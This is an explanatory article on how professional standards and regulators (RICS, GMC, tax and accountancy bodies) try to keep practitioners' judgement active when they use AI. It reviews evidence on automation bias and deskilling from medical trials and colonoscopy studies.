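# How professional standards, panels and collective oversight can keep human judgement active when practitioners use AI

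## Professional judgement and the institutions that regulate it

Professional judgement is a reasoned decision that a trained practitioner makes, and is accountable for, in a particular case that no rule settles. Doctors make such decisions when symptoms fit several diseases, lawyers when a precedent partly fits the facts, and auditors when they decide whether they have enough evidence. In most societies, regulators have legal power to admit people to a profession, set binding rules and remove those who break them. Professional bodies are membership associations that write standards and represent practitioners. Some organisations are both regulators and professional bodies.

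Professional regulation rests on the assumption that the person who signs a decision also made it. AI makes that assumption less reliable, because a radiologist, valuer or junior solicitor can now start with a marked scan, an estimated price or a drafted opinion and simply accept it. Whether practitioners keep reasoning about the case depends partly on the institutions around their work, including written standards, discipline, licensing law, second opinions, training and workplace agreements.

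### A decision that no rule settles

Suppose a mortgage lender asks a surveyor to value a water tower converted into a house. The surveyor would usually find recent sales of similar properties, called comparables, and adjust their prices for the differences. Much of this is routine. In *Comparable evidence in real estate valuation* (2019), the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) tells valuers to measure the house and the comparables by the same method, verify the details of each sale and record why they relied on it. Someone else could later check each of these steps from the file. Some adjustments are also close to arithmetic. If a comparable is in better repair, the cost of renovation gives a starting figure, although RICS warns that a buyer may deduct more for the delay and the risk of overruns.

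The tower may be the only one for a hundred miles, so the valuer has to judge how much extra a buyer will pay for the view and how much less for round rooms and five flights of stairs. RICS acknowledges that for small differences in location, aspect or outlook there is often no direct evidence of how large the adjustment should be, and leaves it to the valuer's knowledge of the local market. It also expects little help here from automated valuation models, which estimate prices from bulk sales data, because aggregated data cannot account for the features of an individual property. A newer AI system might use the floor plan to estimate an adjustment for the stairs, but with no sales of similar towers to test the estimate against, somebody still has to decide whether to believe it.

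Surveyors are still supposed to reach a figure when evidence is thin, as with a "very unusual asset", one of the standard examples in RICS's *Material valuation uncertainty* (2025). They should also comment specifically on what makes the figure uncertain, since a stock caveat is not enough.

Downie and Macnaughton's *In defence of professional judgement* (2009) draws on the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid to define a judgement as an assertion made with evidence, or for good reason, in a context of uncertainty. Without evidence the assertion is a guess, and a certainty such as 2 + 2 = 4 needs no judgement. Their medical example is a treatment that helps 65% of patients. Although the trial evidence is sound, the doctor still has to decide whether the treatment will help this patient, and then whether the likely benefit is worth the risk given the patient's wishes.

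Professional bodies add duties to that core. Jackson (2024), in *Why professional judgement matters in valuations*, writes for RICS that a valuer must decide in the interests of the client and the wider public, and not give way to the client's attitude. For example, the owner of the tower may want a high figure.

The sociologist Andrew Abbott divided professional work into diagnosis, inference and treatment. Faulconbridge, Elmholdt and colleagues (2026) use this scheme in *Generative machine learning in professional work and professional service firms* to examine what AI changes. For the tower, diagnosis is establishing what the building is and what condition it is in, treatment is the figure and the advice to the lender, and inference is the reasoning that leads from the diagnosis to the treatment. Older software mostly found and sorted material for the professional. Generative systems,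 which produce new text and analysis, appear able to interpret and advise as well, which would extend their role to inference.

### Why societies regulate experts, and how

Clients consult professionals for knowledge they lack, and that same lack makes it hard for them to tell good advice from bad. Haupt (2019), in *Governing A.I.’s Professional Advice*, treats this gap in knowledge as the ground for the whole legal framework around professional advice, from licensing to malpractice liability. The other reason for regulation is the harm that errors can cause. Haupt cites the jurist Richard Posner, who ties state control of entry to a profession's capacity to harm society. A missed tumour, for example, may kill the patient before anyone learns of the mistake. Critics reply that licensing also protects practitioners' incomes, but even they tend to accept that controls should be stricter where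 the possible harm is greater.

Regulation usually takes five steps. Entrants first complete education, examinations and a period of supervised work. The regulator then grants them a licence, which is legal permission to practise, or enters them on a register, the public list of those it has admitted. A code states the profession's general duties, such as honesty, competence and confidentiality. Under the code are professional standards, which are written rules on how work must be done, and practitioners can be disciplined for breaking them. Continuing training is meant to keep knowledge current. Complaints and disciplinary procedures deal with failures, and the heaviest penalty is removal from the profession.

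The bodies responsible for each step vary widely by country and profession. In the United States, state boards hold the legal power over doctors, while private national bodies supply much of the expertise. The United Kingdom has one statutory regulator for doctors, the General Medical Council (GMC), which works with the medical royal colleges, chartered bodies that organise each specialty. British surveyors have no equivalent statutory regulator, and RICS, which holds a royal charter, carries out all five steps itself.

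| Step | Doctor in a US state | Doctor in the UK | Chartered surveyor in the UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Medical school, hospital training and a national examination run by private non-profit bodies | The GMC sets standards for medical schools; royal colleges write specialty curricula, which the GMC approves, and run specialty examinations | RICS accredits degrees and assesses each candidate's competence |
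| Licence or register | The state board issues a licence for that state | The GMC keeps a national register and issues licences to practise | RICS admits members and registers valuers; surveyors need no general state licence |
| Code and standards | State law and board rules bind; the American Medical Association, a voluntary body, publishes a code of ethics | The GMC publishes the core duties; royal colleges add specialist guidance | RICS writes both |
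| Continuing training | Most boards require set hours for renewal; private specialty boards run their own certification | The GMC renews each licence, normally every five years, on evidence from appraisals; colleges run training schemes | RICS sets the requirement |
| Discipline | The board can suspend or revoke the licence | The GMC investigates; a tribunal can suspend a doctor or strike the name from the register | RICS can expel a member, who loses the chartered title |

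The line between a binding rule and advice is less sharp than the table suggests. RICS published its text on comparable evidence in 2019 as a guidance note, a recommendation that members could depart from. But RICS also said that it might ask a member to justify a departure, that it would take guidance notes into account in disciplinary proceedings, and that judges probably would too.

Regulators also revise detailed standards faster than codes of ethics. Adams and Leslie (2026), in *Regulating in a Digital Age*, surveyed 119 people working in or with Canadian professional regulators in early 2024. Over half said their organisation had revised its standards of practice in response to technology since 2020, while 28% said it had revised its code of ethics. The sample was self-selected, and several respondents could come from one regulator, so these figures are not the shares of Canadian regulators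 that made such revisions. Many participants were still unsure what to do about AI, and one interviewee had no AI policy and no plans for one.

All five steps act on people. Haupt points out that the threat of sanctions may bring a human practitioner back to the professional standard but is unlikely to have the same effect on an AI system. As long as a licensed person supervises the system, the regulator can regulate its advice through that person. This works only if the supervision is real, which a licence does not guarantee. In Haupt's view, a licensed professional who does not understand the technology is not qualified to supervise it.

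### Three ways to lose judgement

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), drawing on research on aviation and monitoring tasks, describes how it leads people to overlook problems that the system has failed to flag and to act on wrong advice. The *Professional Judgement Guidance* (2022) from the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, gives an example. A trainee auditor runs software that picks out high-risk entries in a company's accounts, and it flags several because staff posted them at a weekend. The trainee knows that this finance team often works weekends, and so has reason to doubt the flags, but gives more weight to the specialised software and plans extra checks on every entry.

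The trainee in that story has the relevant knowledge but does not use it. Experience does not reliably prevent this. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) cites a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, who found automation bias in both novices and experts and concluded that training alone does not prevent it. Practitioners can also fail to use their judgement when no AI is involved. Jackson reported in 2024 that RICS was seeing more cases of valuers who skipped inspections they should have made or failed to verify the information behind a valuation.

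Deskilling is a practitioner's loss of an ability because a system now does the task. *AI-Induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen in a clinic: physicians move from diagnosing patients to validating diagnoses proposed by an AI system, and lose their diagnostic skill through lack of practice. Unlike the trainee auditor, a deskilled physician may be unable to find the error even after stopping to think.

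A trainee may also never acquire the ability. Natali and colleagues call this upskilling inhibition; much of the medical literature calls it never-skilling. When a patient has chest pain, for example, the doctor's first task is to think of several possible causes and put them in a sensible order. BMJ's *Don't let AI steal your first thought* (2026) cites a US study of more than 42 million emergency visits for chest pain, in which only 5.1% ended in a diagnosis of acute coronary syndrome, the group of conditions that includes heart attack, and over half had causes outside the heart. A trainee who always receives the list of possible causes from an AI system practises comparing answers but not producing them. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) describes a variant, mis-skilling, in which the learner absorbs the system's errors as if they were sound medicine.

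The prevalence of deskilling and never-skilling is uncertain. Cottingham (2026), in *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education*, notes that data are few and reports often seem to contradict each other. The distinction between the two problems still matters because different institutions can influence each one.

When practitioners don't use their judgement on individual cases, the remedies have to address how those cases are handled. Regulators can require practitioners to record their reasons, and can discipline those who did not check the AI's output. A second reader can assess the same case, ideally without knowing the first opinion, or several practitioners can discuss it in a case conference and reach a joint recommendation. Managers can also plant known mistakes among real work and count how many the reviewers catch.

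Deskilling is slower and is rarely visible in a single file. Responsibility for addressing it lies with the regulators who set continuing-competence rules, and with the employers, unions and works councils (elected employee bodies with legal rights over changes at work) that influence how much people still do unaided. Schools, supervisors and examiners are responsible for addressing never-skilling, and they can hold a candidate back before the regulator grants a licence. Their influence declines quickly after that. Most practitioners sit their entry examinations once, so the licence is evidence of what they could do on that date but only weak evidence of what they can do after ten years with an AI system.

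### A human name and a human judgement

In 2023 ProPublica reported that Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, had built a system that let its doctors reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. Over two months the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director denied roughly 60,000 claims in a single month.

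Two members of Cigna's health plans sued the company, and The Hospitalist summarised both sides. The plaintiffs argued that California's insurance rules entitled them to a "thorough, fair, and objective" review. Cigna called the suit "highly questionable" and said it used the technology to verify coding on standard, low-cost procedures and to pay physicians faster. A doctor's name either added very little to a clerical check, if Cigna is right, or replaced a review that patients were entitled to, if the plaintiffs are right.

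A decision is human in name only when a licensed person is attached to it, perhaps with full authority to change it, but the outcome would have been the same whoever held the post. In an active human decision, the practitioner has looked at the evidence, has reasons that do not simply repeat the system's answer, and would have had a fair chance of noticing if that answer were wrong. UK data protection law draws a similar line. *UK's data protection reforms take effect*, a briefing by the law firm Travers Smith, explains that a decision falls outside the rules on automated decision-making if a person reviews it and has discretion to alter it, "rather than simply rubber-stamping" what the machine determined. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces that law, noted evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently (ICO, 2026).

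An active decision can gradually become a nominal one without anyone intending it. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) warns that the human "nominally in the loop" may become less and less able to catch the system's errors. It asks whether responsibility then lies with the clinician who accepted a recommendation without proper scrutiny or the hospital that installed the system without safeguards. A pathologist who can no longer read a slide unaided can still sign the report, and nothing in the signature reveals the lost skill.

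Active judgement does not guarantee a better answer. Greengrass cites experiments in which an advanced language model outperformed physicians at several kinds of diagnostic reasoning, and a doctor who overrules such a system after careful thought may well be wrong. Nor does agreeing with a system show that a practitioner was inattentive. A surveyor who inspects the house, checks the comparables and then accepts the model's figure has fully exercised judgement. If a firm's valuers accepted 98% of an AI system's figures, they could be careful people working with a good system, or they could have stopped checking the figures.

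## How AI assistance weakens practitioners' judgement

An observer can't tell careful agreement from unchecked acceptance without knowing which of the AI system's answers are wrong. Researchers therefore plant errors in the answers, and much of the evidence on automation bias among doctors comes from such experiments. Deskilling takes longer to study because researchers have to measure what practitioners can do without the system after months of working with it. Most of the evidence on deskilling comes from colonoscopy, where results are easy to count.

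### Planted errors in a diagnostic trial

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a language model's output critically. For each case, they could choose whether to consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians had sound suggestions throughout. For the other half, the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases. Three assessors marked both the reasoning and the diagnosis without knowing which group an answer came from.

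Physicians offered sound suggestions scored 84.9% on average, and those offered the flawed set scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points overall and 18 points for the first-choice diagnosis alone. These averages probably understate the effect of reading a wrong suggestion, because half the cases in the flawed set contained no planted error and, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT.

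Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the trial cannot show whether training helped, because every participant had taken the course. It shows only that 20 hours of training did not prevent the harm. The trial also had no group working without ChatGPT, so the gap between the groups may partly measure how useful good advice is. If physicians on their own would have scored 80%, for example, the flawed set would have lowered scores by about 7 points and the sound set would have raised them by about 5.

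In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), 181 clinicians who were new to decision-support tools were 12 percentage points less accurate with an AI system's flawed predictions than on their own. The 78 clinicians who had used such tools in practice were 9 points less accurate, so familiarity seems to have helped a little.

### Wrong advice from any source

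In a reply to the Pakistani trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argued that wrong information from any source has this effect. A senior colleague's wrong diagnosis or an outdated textbook might have lowered the physicians' scores just as much. If they are right, the trial measured how doctors respond to bad advice in general, and its result had little to do with automation.

Separating the two explanations requires giving everyone identical advice, some of it wrong, and telling half the participants that it came from an AI system and the other half that it came from a person. If wrong advice does more damage under the AI label, automation matters. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment of this kind with 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Human experts produced all the advice, which was wrong for two of the eight chest X-rays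 that each participant diagnosed.

Radiologists thought less of the advice when it was labelled as coming from AI, but relied on it just as much. The label made no significant difference to the accuracy of the radiologists or the other physicians. Both groups were much less accurate when the advice was wrong, and 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians gave a wrong diagnosis both times this happened.

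This favours Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, although the label sometimes matters. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* describes a later experiment that used the same materials but gave only correct advice. Physicians were more accurate when they believed that the advice came from AI. A label also cannot reproduce the fluent argument that a language model writes about a particular patient. A fuller test of the reply would present a chatbot's erroneous text, word for word, to some physicians as a consultant's opinion, and give a further group no advice.

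For people designing safeguards, the dispute may matter less than it seems. Gaube and colleagues note that doctors typically look at a case before asking a colleague for advice, whereas an AI system can give its answer first. They add that designers can change how an AI system presents its advice, while nobody can regulate the advice physicians give one another.

### Experience, effort and time pressure

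The best-known experiment on automation bias in radiology predates the trial in Pakistan. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the readers believed was a new AI product. There was no such product. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves, and made the first ten correct so that the readers would come to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. The readers had to assign each mammogram to a BI-RADS category, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Sánchez gives the share they got right:

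| Readers | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers lost almost half their accuracy. Sánchez warns against applying these percentages to a clinic, because systems in clinical use make far fewer errors than the study's 12 in 40, and no patient's care depended on the readers' answers.

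The average loss of accuracy depends heavily on the error rate. A wrong suggestion lowered the very experienced readers' accuracy by about 37 points. When 30% of suggestions are wrong, average accuracy falls by 11 points. If only 2% were wrong, it would fall by 0.7 points, provided that readers remained equally easy to mislead. But someone who meets an error once a month may check less than someone who meets one every few minutes, and the experiment did not test this.

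Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI's findings were false, inexperienced readers rated the scans unremarkable in 63% of readings without AI, but in only 23% with it. The very experienced readers stayed at 63%. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings.

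A system can also mislead by failing to mark something. Sánchez describes a 2026 eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cases the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without prompts to 39% with them. Again, the researchers had deliberately chosen a set with many AI errors.

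Effort partly explains why people accept wrong AI suggestions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task. Participants were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions if doing so took extra work or if they viewed AI favourably. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that time pressure in a pathology experiment moved people's final answers closer to the AI's.

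Sánchez offers a related hypothesis, that whether doctors check an AI's output depends partly on the kind of output it is. A doctor can check a box drawn around a suspected growth by looking inside the box. Checking a diagnosis that comes with fluent reasons takes much the same thinking as reaching one independently, so a busy doctor saves more effort by skipping the check. None of the studies in the review tested this hypothesis directly.

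Too much resistance to AI advice is also harmful. *Stuck on Suggestions* links greater professional experience with less reliance on the AI, and warns that experienced people may also underuse accurate advice. In a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians working through complex cases scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. A safeguard that only made doctors more suspicious could therefore lead them to reject many correct answers.

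Copying is also less evident in at least one real clinical setting. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by physicians who had a chatbot's help in a trial with notes by those who did not. A classifier could tell the two sets apart only slightly better than chance, which is evidence against wholesale copying. But researchers cannot plant dangerous errors in the care of real patients, so the trial does not show what these physicians would have done with a bad assessment.

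### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks through a camera for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one, and higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention. AI systems mark suspected growths on the screen as the camera moves. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. They wanted to know how well doctors who have been using AI detect adenomas without it.

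Four Polish centres installed such a system in late 2021. As part of a larger trial, the AI then switched on or off automatically by date, so doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared unaided examinations from about three months before installation with those from the three months after. They left out the first 100 at each centre after installation to give the doctors time to get used to the AI. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. They found adenomas in 226 of 795 unaided examinations before installation (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

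A before-and-after comparison cannot prove that the AI caused the fall, because anything else that changed between autumn and winter could also have caused it. The random switching makes AI days comparable with non-AI days, but it does not solve this problem, because all 19 doctors had used the system by then and the study had no unexposed doctors to compare them with over the same winter.

The later patients were also slightly younger, which tends to lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which tends to raise it. After adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues still found lower odds of detection once the doctors had been using AI (odds ratio 0.69). However, they could not adjust for unrecorded facts, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of the patients.

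Workload may have played a part. The study covers 795 examinations before the installation and 1,382 afterwards, including 734 with AI. Doctors who examine many more patients may look less carefully at each one. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

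Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the paper does not make clear whether all the later patients entered the non-AI group at random. The paper also omits withdrawal times, the minutes a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while drawing the camera out, which can strongly affect detection. The doctors' overall unaided detection rate, 25.7%, was below the American target of 35%, so the result may not apply in the United States. Zhou also mentions a possible mechanism from an earlier study of colonoscopy videos, in which viewers' eyes travelled a shorter distance when AI was marking the image.

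Harm to patients is less certain than the fall in detection. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, and doctors found cancer in six patients before the installation and eight after it. In UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, the gastroenterologist Shazia Siddique suggests this is because cancers and large growths are easier to see.

Siddique also concludes that the best performers are at the greatest risk. The Polish researchers had told The Hospitalist that the fall was larger in centres with higher starting rates. This could have happened without AI, because a centre whose rate is unusually high in one three-month period will tend to fall back towards its normal level in the next.

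In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) dispute that the finding is a reason to retreat from AI. They call the change "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and may turn their attention to something else, such as making sure they have seen the whole bowel lining. They consider this unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. The distinction is reasonable, but the Polish data contain no sign that the freed attention improved anything else.

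In the same correspondence, Budzyń and two co-authors reply that they designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to provide definitive conclusions. They add that if doctors who use AI get worse without it, the unaided groups in the randomised trials may have performed below the doctors' earlier standard, and the trials would then have overstated the benefit of AI.

### Contrary findings from Japan and Norway

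*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed endoscopists at a single Japanese centre from 2021 to 2023. Half the centre's examination units had AI. The study compared 2,356 examinations with AI to 2,356 without it, matching patients with similar characteristics. In the examinations without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates maintained them, and those who had started with low rates showed no significant change.

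Three years is a much better test of lasting effects than three months, but doctors may improve with practice over that time, which could hide a loss of skill caused by AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*.

A letter about the Japanese data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), offers a more worrying interpretation. In the group without AI, doctors found significantly more adenomas of 6 mm or larger, and the rate of invasive cancer was more than double that in the AI group. The letter suggests that AI may draw doctors' attention to tiny growths and away from dangerous ones. If so, AI weakens judgement while doctors are using it, and the adenoma detection rate would not reveal this because it counts tiny and large adenomas equally.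 However, the study was observational, so the two groups of patients may have differed in ways that the matching did not account for.

Pedersen and colleagues ran the closest thing to a follow-up of the Polish study, and Yuichi Mori worked on both. Thirteen Norwegian endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The outcome was the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm. This is a rougher measure than the adenoma rate because it needs no laboratory confirmation.

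| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results differed significantly between the first phase and the last. Individually, six endoscopists got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same.

A difference in timing may reconcile this with the Polish result. When researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, those doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues infer that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. The experienced Norwegians also gained nothing from the AI while they had it, so perhaps they paid it little attention and never came to depend on it.

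The Norwegian figures do not rule out a real decline in detection among experienced doctors. Their odds ratio for detection after the AI was removed, compared with before, was 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. This interval is compatible with no change, but also with a fall of almost a quarter in the odds, and it overlaps with the Polish interval of 0.53 to 0.89. Three of the inexperienced endoscopists performed 25 or fewer examinations after the AI was removed, so their results are weak evidence. The Norwegian study had no unexposed comparison group either.

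The evidence on trainees is mildly encouraging. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that endoscopists who had trained with AI later had better quality measures than those who had trained conventionally. But the study was retrospective and included only six endoscopists, which is too little evidence to dismiss the worry about never-skilling, where trainees who rely on AI never acquire the skill themselves.

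### Long periods, real caseloads and current models

None of these studies lasted more than four years, and a medical career can last forty. Nobody has shown whether unaided ability keeps falling with continued use of AI, levels off, or returns after a few weeks of practice. To find out, researchers would need to test the same practitioners repeatedly and compare them with colleagues who do not use AI. Such colleagues will become harder to find as more hospitals adopt it.

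Real caseloads differ from the experiments in the number of cases and in how often the AI is wrong. Gaube and colleagues gave participants wrong advice in a quarter of cases, Dratsch and colleagues did so in 30% of the test cases, and Qazi and colleagues planted errors in half the cases given to one group. In practice, a radiologist may read hundreds of images, with interruptions, between serious AI errors, and may never learn that an AI answer they accepted was wrong. Responsibility for a real patient could make people more careful than in an experiment, while fatigue and long runs of correct answers could make them less careful. The experiments do not show which effect is stronger.

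The models are also old. GPT-4o is well behind the systems available in late 2026, although the same team has since tested warning signals with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1 in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Gaube and Dratsch used no working AI. Practitioners using a more accurate model have fewer chances to go wrong but a better reason to stop checking, and the remaining errors may be harder to spot than the ones a researcher plants. Sánchez notes that trials are usually large enough to detect benefits but seldom large enough to detect harms, so a lack of strong evidence of harm doesn't show that AI assistance is safe.

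All these studies of professionals come from medicine, and most involve tasks where a laboratory test or a panel of experts can establish the right answer. No laboratory test can check a valuer's adjustment for five flights of stairs. Researchers repeating these experiments with surveyors or lawyers would first have to get experts to agree on which answers were wrong.

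## Professional standards that require a recorded judgement

Most professional bodies have responded to unchecked AI output with responsibility rules, which make practitioners answerable for their work even if an AI system produced it. Some have added procedural rules that require practitioners to do something while the work is under way, such as write down why they trust the system's answer.

Responsibility rules are short and rarely need updating, but they have little effect until someone notices an error. A valuer could accept 200 AI valuations without reading them, and if they all happened to be about right, no client would have reason to complain. A regulator can enforce a procedural rule sooner, because a missing record is a breach even if the valuation was correct. But a valuer can fill in the record without thinking, so a procedural rule helps only if writing the record affects the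 decision or lets someone else check it.

### The surveyors' standard

*AI accountability in professional services*, a briefing for insurers by McArdle and Benz (2026), places RICS among the more prescriptive UK professional bodies. The RICS standard, *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025), took effect worldwide on 9 March 2026. In RICS standards, "must" marks a requirement and "should" marks good practice, which a member can replace with something at least as good. Nearly all the duties concerning AI use "must". They apply only to surveyors who choose to use AI, and Ward (2026) notes in *New standard provides guidance on emerging technologies* that members are free to work without it.

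Suppose a small firm of valuers wants to buy an AI system that finds comparable sales, suggests a price and drafts the report. One of the system's first jobs will be to value a converted water tower for a mortgage lender.

The standard covers only AI outputs that have a material impact on the surveyor's service, so the firm first decides whether the system's outputs will. This depends on whether an output can influence how the surveyor delivers the service and, if so, what kind of influence it has. RICS's examples include a summary that the surveyor relies on in a report and a recommendation about which part of a building to check for a fault. Software that books meeting rooms would normally fall outside the standard, but RICS's supporting guidance page, *Responsible use of AI*, warns that a customer-service chatbot or a tool that drafts emails to clients may fall within it. A system that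 suggests prices clearly has a material impact, so the firm must record that conclusion and its reasons. RICS's Regulatory Tribunal decides any dispute about material impact.

A firm that decides its use of AI is immaterial need not write anything down. Some surveyors objected during the consultation that documenting immaterial uses would create needless work, and RICS's expert working group agreed, according to the *Response to consultation on the Responsible use of AI professional standard* (2025). But this means that a firm that wrongly classes its system as immaterial leaves no record of the mistake.

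Before buying an AI tool, the firm must ask the supplier in writing about matters such as the accuracy of the training data, known gaps in it and the supplier's liability. Suppliers often disclose little, and the firm may still go ahead, but it must identify the risks that the missing information creates. It must also assess in writing whether AI is the most appropriate tool for the task, considering the alternatives, the risk of error and bias, and the consequences of failure. The firm can make this assessment for a whole type of work in a standing policy. For example, the policy might allow the system to price ordinary houses but only to search for comparables when a property is unusual.

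The firm lists the system in a register with its purpose and the dates of first use and next review. It also keeps a risk register, which gives each risk's likelihood, its probable impact, the plan for managing it and a rating such as red, amber or green. The staff who make decisions about AI must review the risk register at least every quarter. Some consultees thought awareness of the risks would be enough, but the working group replied that a register also makes firms consider what to do about them.

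The valuer needs a basic understanding of how different types of AI system work and fail, the risks of wrong output and bias, and the risks to data. RICS doesn't expect expertise in computer science. The standard includes no test of the required understanding, so a training record is likely to be the main evidence of it.

**Telling the client.** Before using the system, the firm must tell the lender in writing when and for what purpose it will do so. The terms of engagement must also explain how the lender can contest the use of AI, seek redress and, where possible, opt out. To upload confidential papers, the firm needs express written consent from those affected.

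**The reliability decision.** The system now suggests £640,000 for the tower, based on six sales. The valuer must apply professional judgement to decide whether this output is reliable, and the written decision has to cover:

- any relevant assumptions;
- the main concerns about reliability, including the underlying data;
- the reason for each concern;
- whether anything could lessen it;
- the effect of the concerns on the output's overall reliability, with a conclusion on whether the output can reasonably serve its purpose.

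For the tower, the valuer might note that the system took the floor area from a sales brochure and that none of the six sales involved a tower. Measuring the rooms would resolve the first concern, but nothing would fully resolve the second, so the valuer concludes that the list of sales is useful but the price is not. A qualified, named surveyor must prepare the decision or supervise its preparation, and accept responsibility for using the output.

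In this example the form has probably improved the work, because somebody went out with a tape measure to answer the question about lessening each concern. A less careful valuer could answer the same questions with "limited comparables, reviewed and considered reasonable", since the standard doesn't specify how much evidence is enough.

The standard also makes rejecting an output more work than accepting it. When a surveyor accepts an output, the written decision can stay in the file unless the client asks to see it. When a surveyor decides that an output cannot reasonably serve its purpose, they must tell the client in writing and include their reasoning or a summary of it. This improves transparency, but the extra effort may discourage a busy valuer from rejecting a doubtful figure, as in the annotation experiment.

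**Dip samples.** Suppose the lender then asks for updated values on 3,000 ordinary houses. RICS accepts that a written decision on each would generally be disproportionate. Instead, the firm must regularly check a random "dip sample" of the outputs, and it remains accountable for all 3,000. The standard doesn't set an error rate at which the firm must stop using the system, or a sample size, which affects how many errors the firm is likely to find.

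Finally, the lender can ask for written information about the system, the checks the firm made before using it and the decisions about reliability. The valuer therefore writes each decision knowing that someone outside the firm may read it.

### Tax, accountancy and law

Seven UK bodies with members in tax work, including the Chartered Institute of Taxation and the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), published joint guidance on 19 January 2026 to supplement their shared code, *Professional Conduct in Relation to Taxation* (PCRT). ICAEW's *Topical guidance covering the application of PCRT to the ethical use* states that members are ultimately responsible for any work they produce, with or without AI. It describes automation bias and advises members to treat AI output as if a less experienced colleague had prepared it.

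The procedures in ICAEW's guidance are less strict. For example, members "should consider" keeping an audit trail and may keep screenshots of their prompts. One of the guidance's cases concerns software that can prepare and submit a tax return with human review switched off. The suggested safeguard is to understand the review options and check the draft before submission. Tax Adviser's *The ethics of AI* (2026) recommends disabling any function that submits documents without review. That would be a stronger safeguard because a busy adviser could not skip the review step, although the adviser could still approve the return without reading it.

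Members who breach the principles of the main code are liable to disciplinary action. The code and the new guidance may also affect advisers outside the seven bodies. Tax Adviser points out that the UK tax authority's standards for agents reflect the code, and that regulators, insurers and courts are likely to draw on the guidance.

In June, the Consultative Committee of Accountancy Bodies (CCAB), which represents five UK and Irish bodies, published a draft *Statement to the accountancy profession on the ethical use of artificial intelligence* (2026) for all professional accountants. It names automation bias and the loss of professional scepticism, the habit of questioning evidence, as risks. It also warns of a "dumbing down" of skills and says accountants should document their judgements and safeguards. Unlike the surveyors' standard, it doesn't set out what that documentation should contain.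 Chartered Accountants Worldwide's *Artificial Intelligence and trust in the Chartered Accountancy profession* describes the same risks but offers firms questions to consider and sets no requirements.

CCAB's ethics group produced its draft with several AI tools. It gave them an initial version and an older statement on sanctions as a template, combined the results, then refined and checked them. The group disclosed this and hoped it would get accountants talking. The process also shows how easily AI can help write sensible prose about scepticism, which matters for any rule that relies on written reasons.

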